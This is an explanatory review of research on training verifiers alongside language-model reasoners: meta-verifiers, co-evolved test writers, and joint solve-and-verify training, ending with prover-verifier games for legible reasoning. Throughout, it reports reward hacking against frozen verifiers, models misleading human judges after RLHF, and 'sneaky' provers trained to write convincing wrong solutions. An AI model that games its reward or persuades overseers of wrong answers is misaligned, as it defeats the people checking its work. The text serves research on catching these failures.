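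With this reward alone, the verifier could invent errors in a flawed proof and still earn full marks for the right score. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and scores whether the errors exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training labels. The verifier's reward then became a product:

$$
R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}
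$$

A correct score now earns no reward if the analysis contains an invented error and the meta-verifier gives it a 0. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were predicted no less accurately. The meta-verifier both measured this improvement and supplied the reward for it, so the figures may overstate the gain.

### A reward for admitting mistakes

The reasoner in *DeepSeekMath-V2* writes a proof and then its own analysis of the proof, ending with a score. Its reward is

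$$
R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\big)
$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the reasoner's own score is to it, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the analysis. The table assumes that the format is correct and that an accurate analysis gets a meta-score of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Reasoner's own score | Reward |
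|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (admits the flaw) | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 (denies it) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (admits the flaw) | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 (denies it) | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Reporting a fatal flaw earns 0.24, but repairing it before finishing earns 1.00. The weights also discourage false claims of correctness. If a proof must be either correct or fatally flawed, claiming that it is correct gives a higher expected reward only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. However, the reward depends on the verifier's score, so a flawed proof still earns the full 1.00 if both the verifier and the reasoner miss the flaw.

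### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the reasoner improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and so do labels for them. Shao and colleagues eventually replaced the mathematicians with this procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes several checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
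3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no valid problem turns up, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to a mathematician or are left out.

This can produce better labels than a single judgment. If the verifier detects a subtle flaw in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one attempt detects it is 57% with eight attempts and 99.9% with 64. Training on the resulting label then teaches the verifier to detect such flaws more often in a single attempt. But if no attempt detects the flaw, the label is 1, and training on it can reinforce the verifier's failure to detect that kind of flaw. The researchers used only automatic labels in their last two rounds, and report that these agreed well with experts' judgments.

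Each round trained the verifier first and then started the reasoner from the verifier's parameters, so the final model can both write and check proofs. Mathematicians graded its contest proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it fully solved four problems and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

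Those results required a very large search. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each one 64 times. In every round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a revision for every pair. With up to 16 rounds, this could produce more than 8,000 revised proofs for one problem. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems with a single attempt per proof, but its own verifier graded those proofs, and that verifier's scores had been used to train the model.

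*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports no run with a frozen verifier, so its contest scores show that the whole system works, but not how much updating the verifier contributed. The scores were among the best in November 2025. AI systems have since moved on to open research problems, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

### Training a programmer and a test writer together

For programming, the verifier can be a model that writes unit tests. A computer runs the tests, so the model doesn't have to judge the program, but the tests can be wrong or too easy. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a method called CURE to train one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model writes 16 of each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests in the training data.

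A program's reward is the number of trusted tests that it passes. A generated test $u$ earns

$$
R_u = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail } u & \text{if every correct program passes } u \\ -\,\text{number of wrong programs that pass } u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Suppose the task is to compute Fibonacci numbers, and six of the 16 programs are correct. A test that the first number is 1 might accept all 16 programs, for a reward of 0. A test that the tenth number is 55 might reject seven wrong programs, for a reward of 7. A mistaken test that the tenth number is 54 would reject every correct program, and if one wrong program returns 54, the reward is −1. If the reward depended only on whether correct programs pass, the easy first test would get the same reward as the useful second one.

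Wang and colleagues derive this reward from the goal of choosing the program that passes the most generated tests. Let $p_u$ be the share of generated tests that are correct. Let $p_{01}$ be the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. On average, each test puts a correct program ahead of a wrong one by

$$
\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}
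$$

If 80% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect tests, $\mu$ is 0.46. Over 16 tests, a correct program then passes about seven more than a wrong one on average. Adding tests makes the choice more reliable when $\mu$ is positive and less reliable when it is negative.

For models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE raised the accuracy of generated tests by 37.8 points on average. Code accuracy rose by 5.3 points for programs written in one attempt and by 9.0 points for programs chosen from 16 using the model's own tests. Training the model only to write programs did not make its tests more accurate, so it was worse at choosing among its programs.

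However, the programs' reward during this training comes only from the trusted tests, not the generated ones, so CURE doesn't show that a test writer provides better rewards if it keeps training. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze a 4-billion-parameter model after CURE training and used its tests as the only reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. A well-trained verifier may therefore not need updates during a short run.

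*RM -RF* (2026) describes another method, UTRL, which trains two models against each other. The test writer learns to produce tests that expose the programmer's mistakes, and the programmer learns to pass them. This pushes the test writer to keep making its tests harder, but the method also needs a way to tell a hard test from a wrong one.

### Frozen and updated verifiers compared

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoners on mathematics with GRPO, and compared keeping the verifier fixed with updating it during training. The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and scores a solution by comparing it with a reference answer. In the updated version, each training step also trains the verifier on pairs of solutions, in the same way as a reward model is trained on human preferences. The better solution in each pair comes from the reasoner and has passed a rule-based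 check. The worse one is a language model's rewrite of it that reaches a wrong answer. The rule-based check is suitable for choosing the better solution because such checks rarely accept a wrong answer, as Huang and colleagues also found. In a separate test, 96% of the solutions that the check accepted were correct.

With a frozen verifier, the reward rose to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while the reasoner's accuracy collapsed. When the verifier was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the reasoner's accuracy kept improving. The updated verifier scored about 89.7% on a fixed set of solutions throughout training, so the updates prevented reward hacking without making the verifier noticeably more accurate on ordinary solutions.

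It isn't clear how the updates achieved this, because the wrong solutions in the pairs were made by rewriting correct ones and weren't examples of the reasoner's own tricks. The protection is also limited, because there are no pairs to learn from if the reasoner stops producing solutions that the rules accept.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) also varied the source of the labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to write short Python programs. Their reward model was deliberately weak, a linear formula based on superficial features of the code. In one run, they kept it frozen. In two others, they refitted it every 25 steps on 10% of the recent programs, using labels from running the programs in one and from a language model that read them in the other. In a fourth run, they rewarded the reasoner directly for the results of running its programs.

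The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks for Hong and colleagues, and the true reward at the end of training, from 0 to 1, for Reddy M and Karmakar.

| Reasoner | Source of new labels | Frozen verifier | Updated verifier | Direct check as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B (mathematics) | Rule-based check | 29.2 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama, 1B (mathematics) | Rule-based check | 24.8 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
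| Qwen, 1.5B (programming) | Running the programs | 0.063 | 0.397 | 0.460 |
| Qwen, 1.5B (programming) | Language model | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.460 |

(*Cooper* prints 38.91 for the first frozen result, but the five scores average 29.2.)

In all four rows, updating the verifier prevented most of the damage, but it did not clearly beat the direct check. Its advantage of about half a point in mathematics is small enough to be chance, and in programming the direct check did better. Where a program can check every solution, these results give little reason to train a second model. The benefit is greater when checking every solution is impractical. With labels from running only a tenth of the programs, the updated reward model achieved 86% of the true reward obtained by running all of them.

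The programming experiment has clear weaknesses. Each figure comes from one run, and a reward model this simple is unusually easy to exploit. With the frozen reward model, the reasoner ended up writing meaningless programs of about 17 tokens. Even with the direct check, the true reward fell from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460, so something other than a stale verifier also hurt training.

The updates worked, but the researchers had also hoped to use the reward model's error on the newly labelled programs as a warning of reward hacking. That error had almost no correlation (0.06) with the actual gap between the reward and the truth.

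The same paper tested which solutions are most worth labelling. In an artificial programming language, 300 labels for the solutions the verifier had ranked highest helped more than 3,000 labels for random ones. This makes sense, because the verifier's mistakes matter on those solutions. On real Python problems, however, random labels did slightly better. In another test, showing a language-model judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate, while training a small model to correct the scores reduced their error by 59%.

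### When no outside check is available

A verifier can also label its own new training data, but then it learns nothing about mistakes it can't already detect. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* tested this over five rounds of 2,000 training steps. After each round, the researchers updated the verifier on the generator's latest output, using the verifier's own labels. Its agreement with the external panel recovered briefly each time and then fell again, and the peak correlation dropped from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

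*Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about videos, updates the verifier every 100 steps with DPO on the best and worst responses in each group. It ranks the responses by a combination of rewards instead of relying on the verifier's own ratings. The answer check counts most, so a response that the verifier rated highly can still rank as the worse one if its answer is wrong.

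Agreement among many answers can partly replace an answer key. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without any reference answers, using the same model as reasoner and verifier. It answers each question 64 times, and the share of answers that agree determines what happens next:

- If at least 60% agree, the program treats the majority answer as correct and uses it to train both roles.
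- If 40% to 60% agree, it trains only the reasoner on the majority answer.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks the five most common answers by substituting them into the problem. If none passes more than half of its checks, the program skips the question.

Li and colleagues found that training the reasoner raised pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from 7.8% to 9.8% when the verifier was kept fixed, and to 18.2% when the verifier was updated too. The fixed verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the reasoner changed. The 8.4-point difference is two or three problems, but the scores are averages over 32 attempts per problem, and updating the verifier also gave better results on the other four benchmarks in the comparison.

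*CoVerRL* (2026) uses a similar approach and reports that more than 90% of its rewards were correct throughout training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both methods outperform the self-labelled updates in the visual experiment, perhaps because many of the verifier's labels come from a vote among answers instead of its own verdicts. But the vote still comes from the same model, so if 60% of the answers to a question share the same mistake, Li and colleagues' method trains the verifier to accept it.

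## Can one model be trained both to solve and to verify?

Reinforcement learning with an answer check labels every rollout as right or wrong, so it already produces the examples needed to train a verifier. If the reasoner is also trained on these examples, developers get a verifier without storing a second model. This is more useful with GRPO than with PPO, because GRPO has no value model that could help choose among solutions after training.

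In the experiments so far, joint training makes a model much better at judging its own solutions and usually slightly better at solving problems on the first attempt. These experiments do not establish whether a model that checks itself does as well as an independent verifier with the same compute.

### Using each rollout twice

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, add a verification task to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model solves problems and learns from the answer check as usual. The program then shows it each solution again with the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No", and SFT trains it to give the right reply. The combined objective of this method, RL^V, is

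$$
J(\theta) = J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid q, o, I)\big]
$$

where $I$ is the yes-or-no question, $c$ is the right reply, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of verification. The program repeats examples from the rarer class, so the model can't do well by always giving the more common reply.

After training, the probability of "Yes" serves as a score for each solution. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. Here are six attempts at the sum of primes below 20:

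| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 77 | 0.7, 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 67 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

A majority vote returns 76, and best-of-N returns 67 because of one overrated solution. Weighted voting returns 77, the correct answer.

Sareen and colleagues report that RL^V raised accuracy on MATH by over 20% with parallel sampling, and matched the ordinary method with 8 to 32 times less test-time compute. Most of their experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters. The gain varies with the comparison. With leave-one-out PPO, which combines PPO's clip with RLOO's baseline, and 512 solutions per problem, the gain was 4% on MATH-500 and more than 10% on a set of physics questions.

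The baseline was a weak verifier, a model with no verification training that had to answer the same yes-or-no question without reasoning first. At the lowest values of $\lambda$, verdicts were right only about 50% of the time on a balanced set, no better than guessing. The reduction in compute therefore mostly shows that a trained verifier is better than an untrained one. A separate verifier trained on saved solutions from the same run was about as accurate as the joint model, so sharing parameters didn't improve accuracy or reduce it much.

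Training a model to verify can also make it worse at solving. With GRPO, raising $\lambda$ lifted verification accuracy to about 80% but cut the share of problems solved from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, the model solved problems best when $\lambda$ was about 1, and it also verified well at that setting.

### A score from the last token

RL^V has to process every solution a second time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, avoid this by reading a score from the model's prediction just after the solution ends. They choose a token $z$ that the model never normally uses. Before training, its log-probability at that point is about −23, whatever the solution says. The score is

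$$
s(o) = \beta_v\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid q, o) - c_{\text{ref}}\big]
$$

with $c_{\text{ref}} = -23$ and $\beta_v = 0.1$. Training adds the squared difference between $s(o)$ and the reward from the answer check to the usual loss. For a wrong solution, the target log-probability stays at −23. For a correct one it rises to −13, which is still only about two chances in a million. A score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct".

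The formula comes from the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which an output's log-probability rises in proportion to its reward. The tiny target may also interfere less with learning to solve problems than SFT on the word "Yes", which would push that word's probability towards 1. Scoring a solution this way takes one extra token.

Yang and colleagues compared models' scores for their own solutions to mathematics problems with scores from external reward models. For solutions from their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the self-scores had an F1 of 79.6, against 77.4 for a process reward model of the same size and 80.0 for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

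The self-scores were less reliable on general reasoning, where F1 during training was 65 to 70. Noisy labels may partly explain the low F1, because the training labels for general reasoning came from general-verifier, the small model that produced a poor reasoner in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment.

### Rewarding only the verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used GRPO with no reward for solving. Their model still writes solutions, which are checked against an answer key, but it is rewarded only for judging correctly whether they are right. The training batches contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The table compares the results of this method and of ordinary training on the same problems, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

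| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to verify solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. However, models trained to solve did not verify as well as models trained to verify. The 3-billion-parameter model judged another model's solutions with 59.8% accuracy before training, 55.2% after training to solve and 65.7% after training to verify.

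A likely reason is that checking a solution often means redoing part of it. The model reasons before giving its verdict, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. Chen and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter models partial solutions with planted mistakes, and the model trained to verify recovered from them most often. The researchers think this model writes less because it checks its work only when something looks wrong.

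However, matching the results of training to solve is a low bar in this experiment. For the smallest model, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify. The largest model scored 70.9% on MATH-500 after training to solve. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists 73.8% for the same model without that training, though with different sampling settings.

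Combining the two objectives worked best when they alternated. A phase of verification training after every few solving steps gave averages of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 for the three models. This beat training only to solve for all three models, and training only to verify for the smallest and largest. For the middle model, it was practically equal to training only to verify. Mixing both objectives into every step gave the largest model only 37.2, below ordinary training. Alternating also takes extra compute for the verdicts and the additional updates.

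### Comparing pairs, and two ways to collapse

A model that scores solutions one at a time has nothing to compare them with. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, describe a programming problem on which a model gave 12 of its 16 programs full marks, although only four were correct. V1 instead shows the model two of its solutions together and asks it to score both. The program converts each score to a number $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and compares it with the truth $y_i$, which is 1 if the solution passes every test and 0 otherwise:

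$$
R_{\text{verify}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbb{I}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)
$$

A score of 0.9 for a correct solution earns a reward of 0.9, as does a score of 0.1 for a wrong one. The reward is zero if the score is more than 0.2 from the truth, because of the indicator $\mathbb{I}$. Without the indicator, a score of 0.5 would always earn 0.5. For a solution that is equally likely to be right or wrong, every other score would also earn 0.5 on average, so the reward would not favour a clear verdict. Singh and colleagues call this failure the safe bet collapse.

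The other failure affects the solver. Two empty programs are easy to judge, because scoring both near 0 earns the full verification reward. If training includes such pairs, the model may begin to write empty or obviously wrong programs. An empty program earns nothing for solving the problem, so the effect probably comes through the parameters that solving and verifying share. When every solution to a problem is wrong, only the verification rewards keep changing the model. V1 therefore trains only on pairs with at least one correct solution, so a group of empty programs earns no verification reward.

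Collapse is harder to avoid when the model's own verdicts are used to reward its solutions. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere trained a model to follow instructions, using its own yes-or-no judgments on a checklist as the reward. The model can increase its reward by writing better responses or by answering yes more often. Without safeguards, its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark with rules that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its reward rose. Dash and colleagues found that training needed labelled examples for the verifier and a penalty for approving everything.

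RL^V, V1 and the method of Chen and colleagues are safer in this respect because an outside check labels the solutions. LaSeR gives its self-score a weight of only 10% in the advantage. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a separate verifier judges the reasoner's self-analysis.

### Better first attempts or better selection?

Pan and colleagues have the model write a solution and a verdict on whether it is correct in one output. A correct solution earns a reward of 1.0 with a correct verdict and 0.5 with a wrong one. A wrong solution earns 0.25 with a correct verdict and nothing with a wrong one. The table shows their results and those of Yang and colleagues, averaged over mathematics benchmarks. The first column in each pair is for reinforcement learning on solving alone.

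| Method and starting model | Accuracy, solving only | Accuracy, joint | Self-verification, solving only | Self-verification, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaSeR, OctoThinker 3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| LaSeR, Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| LaSeR, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |
| FABSVer, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 79.8 |
| FABSVer, Qwen2.5 3B | 32.5 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 77.0 |
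| FABSVer, Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 73.7 |

First-attempt accuracy improved by 0.5 to 2.6 points, and self-verification scores by 21 to 53 points. But the largest gains in self-verification are partly due to how it was scored. LaSeR reports F1 scores, while FABSVer reports the share of correct verdicts. The smallest FABSVer model solves 26.6% of problems, so it could get 73.4% of its verdicts right by always answering "Incorrect", only a little below its actual 79.8%. The largest model would get 55.9% that way, so its actual 73.7% is better evidence that it can tell right solutions from wrong ones.

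Some of the improvement in first attempts has other causes. FABSVer periodically replaces the reference model in its KL penalty with the current model. Without this, the gain for the largest model shrank from 2.4 points to 0.9. LaSeR also uses its self-score to change the rewards for solving. Without that change, its Qwen model scored 41.1, slightly below ordinary GRPO, while its verification F1 stayed near 80. Learning to verify did not by itself improve that model's solving.

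The V1 experiment is a fairer comparison because both methods used eight samples per problem. Ordinary training used eight solutions, while joint training used four solutions and four verdicts. Joint training improved the 4-billion-parameter model's first attempts by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, another programming benchmark.

Singh and colleagues then had both models choose among 16 solutions using the same tournament, which mostly compares solutions with similar scores. The jointly trained model led by 3.6 points on the older version of LiveCodeBench. It had already led by 2.9 points on first attempts, so most of its advantage could come from writing better solutions rather than choosing better among them. Pairwise comparison made a larger difference, as a model trained jointly to score single solutions reached 47.4% on this benchmark,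 compared with 53.9% for V1.

Selection matters most when a model can generate many solutions. Sareen and colleagues used their trained verifier to choose among solutions from the original model. On the first attempt, the original model solved 34.1% of problems and the trained model solved 58.6%. With enough samples, the original model's final accuracy came close to the trained model's, but this doesn't help a user who wants one quick answer.

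### Does a model overlook its own mistakes?

A model that wrongly believes a step is valid may believe it again when it checks the step. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured how much a verifier would help if a solver kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution:

$$
\text{gain} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - \Pr(\text{correct})
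$$

Suppose a model solves half of its problems and accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If it also accepts 40% of its wrong ones, 69% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 19 points. If it accepts 80% of its wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other model families. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose text more closely resembled their own. Reasoning training with GRPO made the Qwen models better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own.

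Shared blind spots are only one possible explanation. A strong model that checks other families mostly checks weaker solvers, whose mistakes may be easier to spot and whose accuracy has more room to improve. Lu and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models check their work unprompted in 96% of their solutions, so the remaining mistakes have already passed one check. The models were only prompted to verify, so the results do not show what joint training would change.

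*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect better. Six models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each solver's errors were, every verifier's odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was its own. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts 20% of comparable errors from other models would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

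How much a model favors its own work depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no sign that models resist proven corrections to their own drafts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that a different model may still make the same mistakes, because the two may have learned from similar data. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can catch some of its own errors by comparing several attempts and, where they disagree, looking up a source or repeating a calculation. An error that appears in every attempt is harder to find this way.

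### More self-checking at the same cost

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how far repeated checking can help. Two models each wrote 128 solutions per problem and scored them many times. For a pair of one correct and one wrong solution, let $p$ be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. This error splits into two parts:

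$$
p = p^2 + p(1-p)
$$

The term $p^2$ is the squared bias, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance. Averaging more scores reduces the variance by making the ranking more consistent. If a model misranks a pair 10% of the time, averaging can bring the error close to zero, but if it misranks the pair 90% of the time, averaging can make the wrong order almost certain.

In the experiments, variance kept falling with more compute while bias levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. They compared three ways of scoring using equal compute: one solution at a time, V1's tournament, and random groups of four. On mathematics and puzzles, random groups beat the better of the other two by 2 to 7 points, while all three did about equally well on programming. Even with random groups, final accuracy remained 14.3 points below pass@128 on average.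 Joint training might reduce the bias, since it changes the model's judgments, but these experiments used existing models without joint training.

All three methods in that comparison have a model judge its own solutions, so the comparison doesn't show whether an independent verifier would do better with the same compute. LaSeR's comparison with external reward models did not equalise compute, and those models had not been trained on its solver's output. Sareen and colleagues trained their separate verifier on the same solutions as the joint model, but they compared only accuracy. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take a verifier from another model family, train it on the solver's labelled solutions, and give both systems the same total compute for training, solving and checking.

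## Does training against a verifier make reasoning easier to check?

A model can earn a reward for correct answers even if no one can follow its reasoning. If a solution to the prime-number problem ends in 77, it earns the full reward whether the lines above are a clear sum or a confusing series of abandoned attempts. Researchers call a solution legible if a person or a weaker model can tell by reading it whether it is right. Training against a small verifier has kept solutions to school arithmetic legible to people, with some loss of accuracy. Later methods largely avoid that loss, but their developers tested them only with models, not people.

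### Right answers that are hard to follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used PPO and an answer check to train a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic. The model's solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

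Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found a similar pattern across 12 open models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They cut the models' chains of thought at many points and had weaker models finish the problems. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but ranked 11th for helping weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helping and third for accuracy, so a model can be accurate and still produce reasoning that weaker models can use.

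Rewarding models for human approval doesn't solve the problem either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers from models trained with a reward model of human preferences. This training increased the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming, without making the models better at either task. Legible solutions therefore have to make it easy for people to reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones.

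### A game between a prover and a verifier

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned both requirements into a game about yes-or-no questions. The prover reads a question $x$ and sends a message $z$, and the verifier estimates the probability of each answer. Their losses are

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{verifier}} = -\log p_v(y \mid x, z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prover}} = -\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)
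$$

where $y$ is the true answer. The prover always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when "yes" is true and tries to deceive it otherwise. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

The result depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, any information in its messages helps the verifier recognise the "no" cases, so under this loss the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can output the right answer and ignore the prover. Anil and colleagues therefore have the verifier commit first, before seeing the question, and the prover respond as well as it can. They prove that the stable outcomes of this game, called verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria,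 are exactly those with a complete and sound verifier, provided that such a verifier exists.

They tried the game on two toy tasks with small neural networks. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign but could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to choose which part. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier's "yes" verdicts were all still correct, whereas a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover had none of its "yes" verdicts correct.

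### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models, with a verifier that judges whole solutions. In their main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data mixes solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
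2. The prover trains with PPO on different problems. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong ones that do.

Both models restart from their original parameters in every round, so only the verifier's training data carries over. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch, the prover's reward is

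$$
R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}
$$

A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful role. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1 even in the helpful role.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky prover multiplies by five both times and gets 75 for the father's age instead of 45. The verifier trained on such solutions in the next round, and new sneaky provers needed more training steps to fool it.

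Whether the verifier became harder to fool depended on the reward and on the verifier's size. When the reward put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, the prover's two roles developed different styles, and the verifier did not become consistently harder to fool. It could have learned to recognise which role wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

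### The test with human judges

In the main human experiment, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They saw balanced numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the original prover, from helpful provers of different rounds, and from the model trained only for correctness. They got no feedback on their judgments. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance, and problems for which a prover's solutions were all correct or all wrong. They collected 15,983 judgments.

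The judges became slower and less accurate as the model was trained for correctness alone. With the helpful provers, they became faster and more accurate with each round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they judged the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is good evidence that making solutions legible to a small model can also make them legible to people. But the problems were easy enough for many judges to solve themselves, so the result may not extend to problems the judges can't solve.

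The paper also reports that people found later sneaky solutions harder to judge. That result comes from a pilot with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected it. Fatigue alone could explain a decline in accuracy.

The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts final accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. The size of the tax is uncertain, partly because Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible.

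### One model solves, another translates

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a separate model to rewrite solutions, and Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026. They first train a solver $s$ only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator $\tau$ rewrites its solutions for a small verifier $v$, while a sneaky translator, which also sees the true answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. The game aims for three properties:

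- The translation is faithful, meaning that it ends in the same answer as the solver's solution.
- The verifier is complete, meaning that it accepts every translation with a correct answer.
- The verifier is sound, meaning that it rejects every text with a wrong answer.

Unlike in the earlier version, completeness doesn't require the solver to be right every time. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly the cases where all three properties hold. The theorem requires that texts that fit their role always earn more than texts that don't, and that among those that fit, more convincing texts earn more. The proof also assumes that the translators can produce any text and that a perfect verifier exists.

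That last assumption limits what the theorem implies about legibility. A perfect verifier could solve each problem itself and ignore the reasoning, in which case even the solver's original text would count as checkable. In practice, training pushes the solver to write clearly only if the verifier is too weak to solve the problems without reading the reasoning.

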